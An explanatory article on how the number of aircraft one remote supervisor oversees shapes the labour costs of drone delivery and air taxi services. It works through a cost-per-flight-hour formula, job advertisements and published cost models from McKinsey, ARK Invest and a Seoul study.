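# Aircraft per operator: how the supervision ratio drives the economics of delivery drones and air taxis

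## What the operator ratio is and why it matters to the business

Delivery drones carry meals and small parcels from shops to customers' gardens, and pilotless air taxis would carry a few passengers across a city. Software flies both, while a remote supervisor on the ground watches over it and steps in when needed. The operator ratio is the number of aircraft that one supervisor oversees at the same time. (The "operator" here is the supervisor, although aviation rules tend to use the word for the company.) Engineers write the ratio as 1:N, so it rises from 1:1, when every aircraft in the air has its own supervisor, to 1:20, when one person supervises twenty. Companies in both businesses plan on high ratios because one wage then pays for the supervision of many flights.

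### What the software does and what the person does

Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses a drone that weighs 5.3 kg, carries about 1 kg, cruises at 104 km/h and delivers up to 10 km away, according to slides it presented at ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. At that speed, the longest outbound flight takes about six minutes.

A trip starts with an order in an app. According to Wing, software allocates drones, charging pads and loading stations across the whole city. A shop employee latches the package to a loading station outside the shop and goes back to work. The drone picks up the package without landing, climbs to a cruising height of about 45 metres and flies to the address. It lowers the package on a tether, again without landing, then flies back to a pad to recharge.

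Nobody steers the drone during its flight. Blanks, in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, describes a navigation system that plans each route, checks the aircraft's health, flags faults and responds to contingencies, meaning events outside the normal plan such as bad weather, a lost radio link or a nearby crewed aircraft. The supervisors work without a joystick or live camera picture, in an office that may be several states away. They follow the flights, watch the weather and other air traffic, monitor the health of the whole system and answer alerts. If a drone has settled badly on its charging pad, a ground worker drives out to move it. Some of the pilot's labour has thus moved to another job, which the operator ratio does not count.

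The supervisor's job differs from company to company. At Flytrex, which delivers food around Dallas, remote supervisors must hold a federal drone pilot's certificate and complete a course of several weeks so that they can take over a drone. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in MIT Technology Review, describes one supervisor, Trevor Wischnewsky, who watches up to ten drones at the busiest times. Weather is the most common hazard. Once, the wind picked up seconds after a drone had taken off, and Wischnewsky brought it back. A supervisor who may have to take over an aircraft has a different task from one who only answers alerts, so a 1:10 ratio may be more demanding at one company than at another.

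An air taxi would fly its trip on the same principle, but with passengers on board and in busier airspace. *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (Lacher, 2025) compiles ideas from a working group that NASA convened. The projects it names include the electric air taxi of Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, and the cargo planes that Reliable Robotics wants to fly without a crew from existing runways. The person on the ground may be unable to move the controls of such an aircraft directly and may only be able to give it high-level guidance, such as a new route.

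Large remotely piloted aircraft usually fly under instrument flight rules today, so their pilots must talk to air traffic controllers by radio and follow their instructions. Drone supervisors mostly don't have this duty. Someone supervising several air taxis could have to deal with several controllers on different frequencies at once, and Lacher asks whether that alone might cap the ratio. Large remotely piloted aircraft are also at an earlier stage than delivery drones. AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026) dates the first remotely piloted cargo demonstration under a US federal trial programme to 31 August 2026.

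### From a pilot and an observer to one supervisor for many

The default US rules for small drones require much more labour. Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, published in eCFR's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), requires someone to be able to see the drone with the naked eye for the entire flight. That can be the pilot or a visual observer, who tracks the drone's position, scans the sky for anything it might hit and stays in constant contact with the pilot. Nobody may act as pilot or observer for more than one drone at a time. A drone with an observer therefore takes two people, and it cannot deliver to a customer 10 km away because it would be out of sight. Australia also limits a remote pilot to one drone unless the regulator approves more, according to the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) guide *Applying for approval to conduct one-to-many RPA operations* (2024).

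To fly without an observer, a company needs permission for flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which no one on the ground can see the aircraft. A detect-and-avoid system usually replaces the observer. It picks up the position signals that other aircraft broadcast and moves the drone out of their way. Wing (2023) announced in December of that year that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had approved its system. AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom* reported that the company could now fly BVLOS without human observers.

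Delivery companies keep their drones clear of each other's by sharing flight plans through common traffic management software. The FAA (2024) first authorised this for Wing and Zipline in the same airspace near Dallas. By June 2026 Flytrex was coordinating nearly 10,000 flights a month that overlapped with those of other companies, according to sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). Keeping that many flights apart by hand would be a full-time job.

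Once nobody needs to see the drone, the pilot doesn't need to be near it. The Virginia Department of Aviation's *Wing seeks exemption for remote drone operation* reports that Wing asked for federal approval to control its drones from a central hub. This allows an intermediate arrangement in which each aircraft has its own remote pilot, who works indoors without an observer. It saves the observer's wage but leaves the operator ratio at 1:1.

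To have one person supervise many aircraft, companies need relief from the one-drone-per-person rule, and they have obtained it case by case. One FAA waiver lets a person act as pilot or observer for several small drones at once, and a 2025 waiver lifts the line-of-sight, observer and one-drone rules together. Air carriers, which Part 107 does not cover, get similar relief through exemptions. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for routine BVLOS flight, Part 108. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the rule would let "flight coordinators" without a pilot's certificate oversee the aircraft, but the agency would still judge each proposal to fly several drones individually. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final text was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

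The operator ratio accounts for only part of the saving in staff, though companies and commentators often credit it with all of it. Ten drones flying at once need 20 people if each has a pilot and an observer. They need ten people with remote pilots at 1:1, and one at 1:10. Ten of the 19 people saved are observers, and detect-and-avoid equipment makes them unnecessary even if the ratio never rises above 1:1.

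### When a team shares the aircraft

When one person supervises ten drones and one drone needs full attention, nobody is watching the other nine. Many researchers and companies therefore think in terms of m:N, where a team of m people shares the supervision of N aircraft. Lacher defines these operations as one or more people supervising two or more aircraft in the air at once, and being responsible and accountable for them, which includes 1:N as the case of a one-person team. Under this definition, automation must also control the flight path and have authority to make many of the decisions, including those that affect safety.

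A team of four supervising 400 drones can share work in a way that one person supervising 100 cannot, although both arrangements average 100 drones per person. NASA slides from 2019 list 4:400 as the long-term goal of a small-drone delivery project, with an initial goal of 1:4. If one drone takes up all of one person's time, the other three can divide the remaining 399 between them, at 133 each. A lone supervisor at 1:100 has no one to take the other 99. Handovers add work, since one person must pass each aircraft on and another must take it over without losing track of what it is doing. Urban Air Mobility News mentions take-off, landing, mechanical failures and crowded airspace as moments when handovers may come up, which is also when the supervisor is likely to be busiest.

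The ratio alone doesn't fully describe the work. NASA's m:N working group, now renamed the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations group, no longer concentrates only on the number of people per aircraft, Commercial UAV News reports. The large numbers of aircraft one person supervises in drone light shows are poor evidence for deliveries, because light-show drones fly together in one place over controlled ground, while delivery drones are on separate errands in different neighbourhoods. In its guide, CASA says that having aircraft in separate areas makes it particularly hard for the pilot to maintain situation awareness, the knowledge of what the aircraft and the traffic around them are doing and will do next. CASA also warns that it can be hard to tell which of many aircraft is in trouble, and that sometimes the only safe course is to end the flight of all of them.

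### Three numbers that people call the ratio

When a company gives its ratio, it may mean any of three things. One is the maximum a regulator permits. Wing's slides for ICAO list up to 32 aircraft per pilot, with a separate limit of six "nests", the sites from which the drones fly. Another is the number of aircraft in flight per person on duty, such as the ten Wischnewsky has at the busiest times. The third is the size of the fleet per employee, which includes drones that are charging or in the workshop, and staff who never supervise flights.

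A hypothetical company has 60 drones and permission to fly at 1:20, so one person may supervise up to 20 drones at once. It employs 20 people: six remote supervisors, who work in shifts, and 14 ground workers and mechanics. At lunch and dinner, 24 drones are in the air, which is too many for one supervisor, so the company keeps two on duty throughout its 12-hour day. An average of 12 drones are in the air over that day.

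| What the number measures | Calculation | Aircraft per person |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted ceiling | Set by the regulator | 20 |
| In flight per person on duty, at the peak | 24 drones ÷ 2 supervisors | 12 |
| In flight per person on duty, on average | 12 drones ÷ 2 supervisors | 6 |
| Fleet per employee | 60 drones ÷ 20 employees | 3 |

The company could truthfully report its ratio as 20, 12, 6 or 3. The wage bill depends on the average number in flight, because each supervisor's pay is spread over six flying drones, whatever the permit allows. Safety depends more on the peak and on what goes wrong during it. A cost forecast that divides a supervisor's wage by the permitted maximum would put this company's supervision cost per drone at less than a third of its actual level.

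### Why the crew weighs so heavily on a small aircraft

An airliner with 180 seats and two pilots spreads the cost of each pilot over 90 seats, while an air taxi with one pilot and four passengers spreads it over four. If a pilot costs $60 an hour in both, that adds 67 cents per seat to each hour of flight in the airliner and $15 in the air taxi. Airline pilots earn far more than that, but even at five times the pay, the airliner's cost would be only $3.33 per seat. A delivery drone carries a single parcel. At Wing's cruising speed, it could make about five round trips of maximum length in an hour of flying, so a person paid $60 an hour to watch one drone would add about $12 to every delivery, which is a lot on top of the price of a takeaway meal. McKinsey's *Flying-cab drivers wanted*, an analysis from the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, estimated that a seat-kilometre in a piloted air taxi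 could cost up to twice as much as in an autonomous one. That comparison is with no pilot at all. Sharing a remote supervisor among several aircraft would save somewhat less, because the supervisor still has to be paid.

*Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* (Walsh, 2026) reports on a plan for up to 130,000 deliveries a day across the Phoenix and Tucson areas. If each flight lasted 15 minutes and Zipline spread the flights evenly over 15 hours, about 2,200 drones would be in the air at any moment. The company would need about 2,200 supervisors on duty at once at a ratio of 1:1, or about 110 at 1:20.

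It is clear why nobody plans to run these services at 1:1, but much less clear how far above that ratio they need to go. How much of the business case depends on the operator ratio, and does the evidence on human supervisors support the ratios that companies want? If most of the saving arrives by 1:5 or 1:10, a company gives up little by waiting for better evidence before it goes higher, but if the business is profitable only at 1:50, the company has a strong reason to push for that ratio whether or not anyone has shown that one person can supervise 50 aircraft.

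## How the ratio enters the cost of a flight hour

Dividing a supervisor's hourly wage by N would give the cost of supervision if the supervisor never took a break and all N aircraft were always in the air. Neither is realistic, so a usable formula needs two more terms. The formula gives the labour cost of supervision per flight hour, where a flight hour is an hour that one aircraft spends in the air, excluding time on the charging pad.

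### From a wage to a cost per flight hour

Staffing one supervisor's desk for an hour costs w × k, where w is the loaded wage and k is the staffing factor. The loaded wage is an employee's full hourly cost, which includes pay, benefits, training and a share of overheads such as the office. The staffing factor is the number of paid hours needed for each hour the desk is staffed. It is greater than one because the company also pays people to cover breaks, overlap with the next shift at handovers and stand by in reserve.

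During that hour the supervisor may oversee up to N aircraft, but usually there are fewer in the air. The use rate, f, is the average share of the permitted N that is actually in flight. On average N × f aircraft are flying, so between them they complete N × f flight hours. Dividing the cost of the desk by the flying it supports gives the labour cost per flight hour, L:

L = w × k / (N × f)

This example uses round numbers that describe no particular company: a loaded wage of $50 an hour, a staffing factor of 1.3 and a use rate of 0.5. An hour at the desk costs $65. At 1:1 it supports half a flight hour on average, so a full flight hour costs $130 to supervise. At 1:20 it supports ten flight hours, at $6.50 each. If a delivery takes a 15-minute round trip, an aircraft makes four deliveries per flight hour, and supervision costs $32.50 per delivery at 1:1 and $1.63 at 1:20.

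| Operator ratio | Labour cost per flight hour | Per delivery | Saving per flight hour from one more aircraft | Share of the possible saving already made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | $130.00 | $32.50 | $65.00 | 0% |
| 1:3 | $43.33 | $10.83 | $10.83 | 67% |
| 1:5 | $26.00 | $6.50 | $4.33 | 80% |
| 1:10 | $13.00 | $3.25 | $1.18 | 90% |
| 1:20 | $6.50 | $1.63 | $0.31 | 95% |
| 1:50 | $2.60 | $0.65 | $0.05 | 98% |

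The $130 at 1:1 covers the supervisor alone, without a visual observer.

### Most of the saving comes early

Each extra aircraft saves less than the one before it. As long as w, k and f stay the same, L(N) is simply L(1) divided by N. Moving from N to N + 1 therefore saves

L(1)/N − L(1)/(N + 1) = L(1) / (N(N + 1))

In the example, the second aircraft saves $65 per flight hour, the third another $21.67 and the twenty-first 31 cents. Even an infinite ratio could save no more than the original $130. At a ratio of 1:N, a company has made 1 − 1/N of that saving, or two thirds at 1:3 and 95% at 1:20. Going beyond 1:20 can save at most another $6.50 per flight hour.

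Doubling the ratio always halves the cost of supervision, so percentages can hide how quickly the dollar savings shrink. Going from 1:1 to 1:2 saves $65 per flight hour, while going from 1:20 to 1:40 saves $3.25. Small savings may still matter to a delivery company. Going from 1:20 to 1:50 saves 98 cents per delivery, which is trivial next to the $32.50 that supervision costs at 1:1 but a lot if the customer pays only a few dollars.

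### Empty places at the desk

The ratio and the use rate enter the formula only as a product, N × f, which is the average number of aircraft in flight per supervisor on duty. Raising the maximum ratio saves nothing if that average stays the same. A company at 1:20 with a use rate of 0.25 has five aircraft in the air per supervisor, and so does a company at 1:10 with a use rate of 0.5. Both pay $13 per flight hour in the example.

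The use rate falls below 1 mainly because demand has peaks. Air traffic control has the same problem. According to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), the FAA's staffing models estimate how many controllers each facility needs on a day at the 90th percentile of traffic. On most days, a facility with that many controllers has more than it needs.

The number of supervisors on duty must also be a whole number. Suppose the same hypothetical company, with 24 drones in the air at its peaks and 12 on average, keeps enough supervisors on duty all day to cover the peak. With the same wage and staffing factor as before, its costs follow the formula's smooth curve only at first.

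| Permitted ratio | Supervisors on duty | Use rate | This company's cost per flight hour | Cost if the use rate stayed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 24 | 0.50 | $130.00 | $130.00 |
| 1:3 | 8 | 0.50 | $43.33 | $43.33 |
| 1:10 | 3 | 0.40 | $16.25 | $13.00 |
| 1:20 | 2 | 0.30 | $10.83 | $6.50 |
| 1:24 | 1 | 0.50 | $5.42 | $5.42 |
| 1:50 | 1 | 0.24 | $5.42 | $2.60 |

Raising the ceiling from 1:20 to 1:23 would save this company nothing, because it would still need two supervisors at the peak. Raising it to 1:24 would halve the cost, because one supervisor would be enough. A higher ceiling would save nothing more, since someone has to be on duty. Only a company with much more traffic could make use of 1:50.

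The same company could also cut its costs without changing the ceiling. If the peaks last four hours a day in total, it could keep one supervisor on duty throughout and add a second only during the peaks. That would reduce desk hours from 24 to 16 a day and the cost from $10.83 to $7.22 per flight hour. Supervisors might want extra pay for coming in twice a day, which would use up part of the saving.

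Operators can also raise the use rate by running several cities from one room. Suppose three cities each have ten drones in the air at the peak and five on average, and the ceiling is 1:20. If each city is run separately, they need three supervisors, each overseeing five aircraft on average, and supervision costs $13 per flight hour. A shared room needs only two supervisors, with an average of 7.5 aircraft each, which lowers the cost to $8.67. If the cities are in different time zones, their lunch peaks don't coincide and the use rate may rise further.

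Empty places can still be useful. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024), which models remote supervision of driverless cars, notes that a team may seldom work at capacity and that this could make the job easier. Empty places also leave room for a sudden rush of orders. A company that pushes its use rate towards 1 saves money by giving up this spare capacity.

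The example probably makes high ratios look better than they are, because it uses the same use rate at every N. A pilot on board has to wait with the aircraft on the ground, which is expensive. The FAA's *Labor Cost Factors*, a guide for estimating the costs and benefits of regulations, gives the pilot's pay on a small single-engine turboprop as $247, which appears to be per flight hour. It also gives an average commercial pilot's salary as $138,010, or $66 an hour over a 2,080-hour working year. The two figures come from different surveys, but they suggest that an owner pays for nearly four hours of a pilot's time per hour flown, compared with 2.6 hours (k divided by f) in the example at 1:1.

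A remote supervisor can do better than that even at 1:1, by switching to the next drone as soon as one lands. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) argues that developers of driverless cars may never use one remote operator per vehicle, because the only saving over a driver in the car would come from outsourcing the job at lower wages. This argument seems to leave out the waiting time that switching saves. If quick switching raised the use rate at 1:1 to 0.9, a flight hour would cost $72 in the example rather than $130. Moving to 1:3 with a use rate of 0.5 would then save 40%, well below two thirds.

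The formula also includes a share of an operator's cost for every aircraft in flight, whether or not it needs help. An estimate for driverless cars suggests how much cheaper help on request could be. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns* cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumes that a car needs help once in 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's cars disengaged from automated driving in California in 2018, and that each call takes five minutes. At $50 an hour and 2,080 hours a year, those operators would cost about two cents per hour of driving. But a car can often pull over and wait for an operator, while a drone in the air can wait only as long as its battery lasts. If drones needed help as rarely as those cars, nearly all of the $6.50 at 1:20 would pay for watching them rather than helping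 them.

### What supervisors earn

Job advertisements give a fair idea of what these jobs pay. Zipline's *Fleet Commander (Remote Pilot in Command)* (2026) offers $34 to $45 an hour in South San Francisco for making the final safety decisions for "multiple concurrent aircraft". Wing's *sUAS Flight Operator (FTC)* (2024) offers a base salary of $115,000 in the Dallas area, or about $55 an hour over 2,080 hours, plus a bonus. Amazon (2026) offered $23 to $40 an hour in Houston for a flight monitor, who watches all active drone flights in a region. The jobs aren't identical. For example, Wing requires an aviation medical certificate, and Amazon's monitors must be able to lift 50 pounds.

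These figures all exclude the cost of benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts the average cost of a full-time worker in US private industry at $54.00 per hour worked in June 2026, of which $36.97 was wages and salaries. Multiplying pay by about 1.46 therefore gives a rough cost with benefits. This multiplier already covers paid leave, so the staffing factor shouldn't count holidays again.

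| Job | Advertised pay per hour | With benefits | Cost per flight hour at 1:1 | At 1:20 | Per delivery at 1:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon flight monitor | $23–40 | $34–58 | $88–151 | $4.42–7.54 | $1.11–1.89 |
| Zipline fleet commander | $34–45 | $50–66 | $130–172 | $6.50–8.58 | $1.63–2.15 |
| Wing flight operator | about $55 | $81 | $211 | $10.53 | $2.63 |

The table keeps k at 1.3 and f at 0.5. The illustrative $50 is probably low for a US company, because it only matches the bottom of Zipline's range with benefits and excludes overhead. The FAA calls a labour cost "fully loaded" only when it includes overhead, and recommends using that cost when a change involves a large expansion of operations and equipment as well as staff. It says overhead in aircraft manufacturing has historically added 50 to 100% to pay and benefits. An office presumably needs less overhead than an aircraft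 factory, but even 25% would raise Zipline's range to about $62 to $82.

Pilots of larger aircraft are paid more. Reliable Robotics' *Part 135 Line Pilot (Pacific Operations)* (2026) offers $130,000 to $150,000 a year to fly Cessna 208s both from the cockpit and remotely. Over 2,080 hours, that is $62.50 to $72 an hour, or $91 to $105 with benefits. But the usual schedule in the continental United States is 14 days on and 14 days off, or about 182 working days a year. At eight hours a day, the salary alone would be $89 to $103 an hour.

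The staffing factor of 1.3 isn't generous either. Suppose an eight-hour shift includes an hour of breaks and a 15-minute overlap with the next supervisor. That leaves six and three-quarter hours of cover for eight paid hours, a factor of 1.19. Zipline also expects its supervisors to travel about 10% of the time, for training, the launch of new sites and other support. If they spend one working day in ten away from the desk, the factor rises to 1.32, with nobody in reserve. At the upper limit in Amazon's advertisement, 25% travel, it would be 1.58. (Training days can go into w or k, but not both.)

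Higher pay raises the labour cost per flight hour by the same proportion at every ratio. Each increase in the ratio therefore saves more dollars but the same share of the possible saving, two thirds of which is still reached by 1:3. A company that pays $81 an hour and operates at 1:20 has the same labour cost per flight hour as one that pays $50 and operates at about 1:12.

Pay and staffing may also depend on the ratio. Someone who supervises 50 aircraft might expect higher pay than someone who supervises five, and limits on human attention might require more breaks or a colleague on standby. A company that had to double its staffing factor to double its ratio would save nothing.

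### What the formula leaves out

L covers only the cost of supervision. A company also pays for ground staff, maintenance, aircraft, energy, insurance and the automation that makes a high ratio possible. McKinsey's *Drones take to the sky, potentially disrupting last-mile delivery* estimates a total cost of $1.50 to $2 per delivery at 1:20. The example's supervision cost of $1.63 per delivery at the same ratio would use up most or all of that.

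In *A Sequential Framework for Urban Drone Delivery*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2026) model drone delivery in Seoul and estimate an operating cost of $1.18 per delivery when all the drones fly from one hub. The estimate has no separate item for remote supervisors. Replacement batteries account for 37 cents, replacement motors for 10 cents and electricity for 4 cents. The other 67 cents covers the hub's rent, utilities, upkeep and ground staff wages. With four hubs the total rises to $2.20, mostly because of extra rent and labour.

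Ground work could cost as much as supervision in the United States. Nam and colleagues assume four minutes of labour per flight for handling the cargo, changing the battery and checking the drone, and a wage of $8.85 an hour for hub staff, based on the Korean minimum wage. Flytrex has advertised $17 an hour for ground workers, called runners, in the Dallas area. With benefits at the average rate, four minutes of a runner's time costs about $1.65, almost exactly what supervision costs at 1:20 in the example. At 1:50, ground work would cost two and a half times as much as supervision. Drones like Wing's, which recharge on pads, need less handling.

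Maintenance also needs skilled people. The FAA gives the average salary of an aircraft mechanic as $76,260 in 2023, or about $37 an hour, which is within Zipline's pay range for supervisors. A mechanic's workload depends mostly on how much the drones fly and how often they break, so assigning more drones to each supervisor doesn't reduce it. It doesn't reduce battery or electricity costs either. Insurance could become more expensive if insurers consider a high ratio riskier.

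These other costs shrink the effect of the ratio on the final price. Suppose they come to $20 per flight hour, or $5 per delivery. Going from 1:1 to 1:20 would then cut the total from $150 to $26.50 per flight hour, or by 82%. Going from 1:20 to 1:50 would cut the supervision cost by another 60%, but the total by only 15%, to $22.60.

Automation differs from the other costs because a higher ratio may require more of it. Software has to take over work the supervisor no longer has time for, and the company has to test that software and convince the regulator it is safe. Zipline's advertisement says of its delivery system that "the drone is only 15% of what we've built". This suggests how much a company has to develop besides the aircraft, though the figure isn't a share of cost.

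A higher ratio pays only if it saves more in labour than the extra automation costs. Suppose each step up in the ratio needs $10 million of additional development, and the company flies 500,000 hours a year, enough for two million deliveries. In the example, the step from 1:1 to 1:3 saves $43 million a year and pays for itself in about three months. The step from 1:20 to 1:50 saves just under $2 million a year and takes about five years to do so. With ten times the traffic, it would take about six months.

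## What drone delivery cost models assume

Published estimates of what a drone delivery costs, or soon will cost, run from less than a dollar to $17. Much of that spread comes from differences in how many people forecasters assign to each drone.

### McKinsey's fall from $13.50 to less than $2

The estimate of $1.50 to $2 per delivery with one operator per 20 drones comes from a model McKinsey published in January 2023. In the same model, a delivery costs about $13.50 when each operator flies one drone and a visual observer watches the airspace, as most countries then required. Labour accounts for up to 95% of that, and energy, the aircraft, maintenance and insurance make up the rest. The parcel is a six-inch cube that travels no more than five miles, according to the chart description in McKinsey's *Two if by land, one if by drone*.

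The article gives no wages or flight times, but its totals allow a rough reconstruction. Labour is 95% of $13.50, or $12.83, which leaves $0.68 for everything else. Dividing the labour by 20 gives $0.64, so the total at 1:20 should be $1.32. McKinsey's range is higher, at $1.50 to $2.00. Talking Logistics' *How Much Would You Pay for Drone Delivery?* quotes a Wall Street Journal article that puts McKinsey's figure at $1.80.

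Several assumptions could account for the 48 cents. If labour is about 91% of the $13.50, the same division gives roughly $1.80. The result is similar if a supervisor is allowed to oversee 20 drones but has only about 11 in the air on average. Alternatively, about 50 cents of labour per delivery may go on work such as loading, which doesn't shrink as the ratio rises. Or McKinsey may have included the cost of the detect-and-avoid and traffic management systems that it considers necessary for 1:20.

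The ratio may not account for the whole drop from $13.50 to $1.80, because the observer is also removed. Suppose the $12.83 pays for a pilot and an observer on equal wages, at $6.41 each. Removing the observer would then account for 55% of the saving, cutting the cost to $7.09 with the ratio still at 1:1. But according to a footnote in McKinsey's article, the observer can also be the operator. If the model has only one person per drone, the entire labour saving comes from the ratio, although that person still has to stop watching the sky before taking on a second drone.

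| Arrangement | Cost per delivery if one person does both jobs | Cost per delivery if pilot and observer are two people |
|---|---|---|
| Line-of-sight rules | $13.50 | $13.50 |
| No observing duty, 1:1 | $13.50 | $7.09 |
| 1:3 | $4.95 | $2.81 |
| 1:5 | $3.24 | $1.96 |
| 1:10 | $1.96 | $1.32 |
| 1:20 | $1.32 | $1.00 |
| 1:50 | $0.93 | $0.80 |

Either version is plausible. A ten-mile round trip at Wing's cruising speed takes a little over nine minutes. If each delivery takes 12 minutes of staff time, $12.83 would pay one person $64 an hour or two people $32 an hour each.

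The ratio a company needs also depends on what the drone competes with. McKinsey figures in The Wall Street Journal put the cost per parcel at $3 for an electric car that carries five and $1.90 for a van that carries 100. If we add enough to both columns of the table to reach $1.80 at 1:20, the drone becomes cheaper than the car at 1:5 with a two-person crew at the start, or at 1:7 with one person. It becomes cheaper than the full van only at about 1:16 to 1:18. A van on a 100-parcel round can't deliver hot meals, so a restaurant delivery service needs 1:20 much less than McKinsey's headline comparison suggests.

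### ARK's 88 cents

An older forecast shows how sensitive these models are to the ratio. In *How Can Amazon Charge $1 for Drone Delivery?*, written for the investment firm ARK Invest, Keeney (2015) estimated that Amazon could deliver 400 million parcels a year by drone at about 88 cents each. Operators were by far the largest expense, with 6,000 people at $50,000 a year costing $300 million, or 75 cents per parcel. Mobile data for the video that operators would use in remote landings would cost $25 million, maintenance $15 million and electricity $4 million.

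Keeney meant the forecast to show that Amazon could charge $1 and make a profit, but recognised that labour was the one assumption that could overturn this result. If each operator could handle only half as many drones, Amazon would need 12,000 operators and the cost would nearly double to $1.63.

Keeney assigns 10 to 12 drones to each operator on duty. The 6,000 operators work in two eight-hour shifts, so 3,000 are on duty at a time and can supervise 30,000 to 36,000 drones, which is consistent with the fleet of 30,000 to 40,000. Dividing the fleet by all 6,000 operators gives only five to seven drones each, because it includes the operators who are off duty. The ratio of 10 to 12 counts the whole fleet, including drones on the ground, so the number in flight per operator would be lower.

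But the forecast doesn't account for days off. At Keeney's 30 deliveries per drone per day, delivering 400 million parcels a year takes about 36,500 drones flying every day. Staffing 3,000 desks for 16 hours a day all year takes 17.5 million hours, but 6,000 employees working 2,080 hours a year supply only 12.5 million. Amazon would need about 8,400 operators even if nobody took a break or fell ill. That raises the labour cost to $1.05 per parcel and the total to $1.18, above the $1 price. With benefits at the average US rate, labour alone would cost $1.54 per parcel.

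Wang (2015), in *The Economics of Drone Delivery*, objected that the forecast ignored depreciation, the drones' loss of value as they age. At the $1,000 to $3,000 per drone that Keeney assumed, writing off the drones and batteries over two years would add only 10 cents per parcel. But Amazon's trial drones cost $146,000 each to build, according to Wikipedia's *Amazon Prime Air*. Spreading the cost of 36,500 such drones over five years would add $2.66 per parcel, more than three times what Keeney allowed for operators. Mass production should lower the price considerably, but a cost model clearly can't leave out the aircraft.

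Wang also mentions other analyses from the time that assumed more pilots and estimated $10 to $17 per delivery. McKinsey's $13.50 is in the middle of that range.

### A model that starts with the ground crew

The Seoul model that Nam and colleagues published in November 2026, which leaves out remote supervisors, works out staffing from the number of flights and the work each flight creates on the ground:

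Staff on duty at a hub = (minutes of ground work per flight × flights per hour ÷ 60, rounded up) + base staff

Each flight takes four minutes of ground work, and each hub also needs one base worker for management and support. With a single hub, the drones make 28,456 flights a month over 540 opening hours, or about 53 an hour. The ground work takes 3.5 people, rounded up to four, and the base worker brings the total to five. At $8.85 an hour, their wages come to about 50 cents of the $1.18 cost per delivery.

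Staffing costs rise as the network spreads over more hubs, because each hub needs its own base worker and rounds up its own headcount. Two more base workers at each of four hubs would raise the cost per delivery from $2.20 to $3.00, an increase of 80 cents, which is more than the 75 cents Keeney allowed for all of Amazon's operators. The cost per delivery falls as demand grows. At a single hub, it falls to $1.00 with about five times as many deliveries and rises to $1.71 with a quarter as many.

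The cost of the missing supervisors is easy to estimate. The single hub has 20 drones, each making about 47 flights of 22 minutes per day. Each drone is in the air for 17.5 of the hub's 18 opening hours, so about 19 are flying at any moment, and one supervisor could cover the city at a ratio of 1:20. At the ground staff's wage, that supervisor would add 10 cents per delivery. At 1:1, 20 supervisors would add $2.00 and nearly triple the total cost per delivery.

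At 1:4, the hub would have five supervisors and five ground workers. At any higher ratio, the ground crew would be the larger group, though supervisors usually earn more. Zipline's advertised pay for a supervisor is 2 to 2.6 times what Flytrex has offered its runners. With that difference, the two payrolls would be equal at a ratio between 1:8 and 1:11. Above that, speeding up loading may save more than raising the ratio further.

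These numbers rest on some optimistic assumptions. Nam and colleagues count loading as work for the staff but not as time on the ground for the drone, so the drones fly almost without a pause. They also staff for average demand rather than peaks. In their model, each flight makes 1.7 deliveries on average because a drone can visit several districts on one trip, whereas most delivery drones carry one order. They expect real costs to be higher because the model leaves out depreciation, insurance, traffic management fees and employers' costs on top of wages. They cite another model, by Bao and colleagues, that includes the purchase of drones and batteries and puts the cost at €4.17 per parcel.

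### Work that a higher ratio doesn't reduce

Someone has to load each order onto a drone, no matter how many drones one supervisor oversees, and the labor cost per order depends on demand. At Manna, an Irish company that delivers takeaway food in suburbs, one remote pilot can monitor up to 20 aircraft, and a base with four drones can make just over 30 deliveries an hour, according to Sacra's *Manna's low-cost airline approach*, an analysis based on an interview with Manna's founder, Bobby Healy. A loader paid the same as a Flytrex runner would cost about $25 an hour with benefits, or about 83 cents per delivery if there were enough orders for 30 deliveries an hour.

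Few bases are that busy all day. Sacra's *Repeatable suburban drone hubs* reports that Manna's base in Blanchardstown, near Dublin, made about 45,000 deliveries in 18 months, or 82 a day. At its peak rate of just over 50 an hour, the base could make a day's deliveries in less than two hours. If one loader stayed for a 12-hour day at the same pay, loading would cost $3.63 per delivery. Wing avoids some of this cost because shop employees load the drones, although the shop still pays for their time.

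Drone design can also make battery handling quicker. According to Sacra's *Amazon well-funded but operationally challenged*, Manna's cargo bays double as batteries, so a worker can load the order and replace the battery in one swap, and the drone can leave again after about 60 seconds. Wing is working on an automatic loader for its sites at Walmart stores. Companies can therefore cut ground labour with better equipment and more orders.

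Maintenance is harder to estimate because the models contain little detail about mechanics. Nam and colleagues price replacement batteries and motors but include no staff to fit them other than the hub's general workers. A mechanic on the average US salary costs about $54 an hour with benefits. If every 100 flights required one hour of a mechanic's time, maintenance labour would add 54 cents per delivery. In the Seoul model, a drone makes 100 flights in just over two days.

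In a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, one of Zipline's investors, chief executive Keller Rinaudo Cliffton gives maintenance as an example of what gets hard at large scale (*Inside Zipline's Autonomous System*). Zipline wants its drones to fly themselves to a depot when they need attention. That would save mechanics travel time, but they would still have to do the repairs.

### What companies have reported

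Companies seldom publish their costs, and the few available figures measure different things. Amazon's figures come from internal documents that Business Insider reported in 2022. They put a trial delivery at $484 or more and forecast $63 for 2025. Molla, in *Amazon drone delivery costs customers $9.99 but Amazon a lot more*, describes the $63 as a loss per package, while Wikipedia gives it as the cost. Either way, it was a forecast from three years earlier, so it doesn't show what Amazon spent in 2025.

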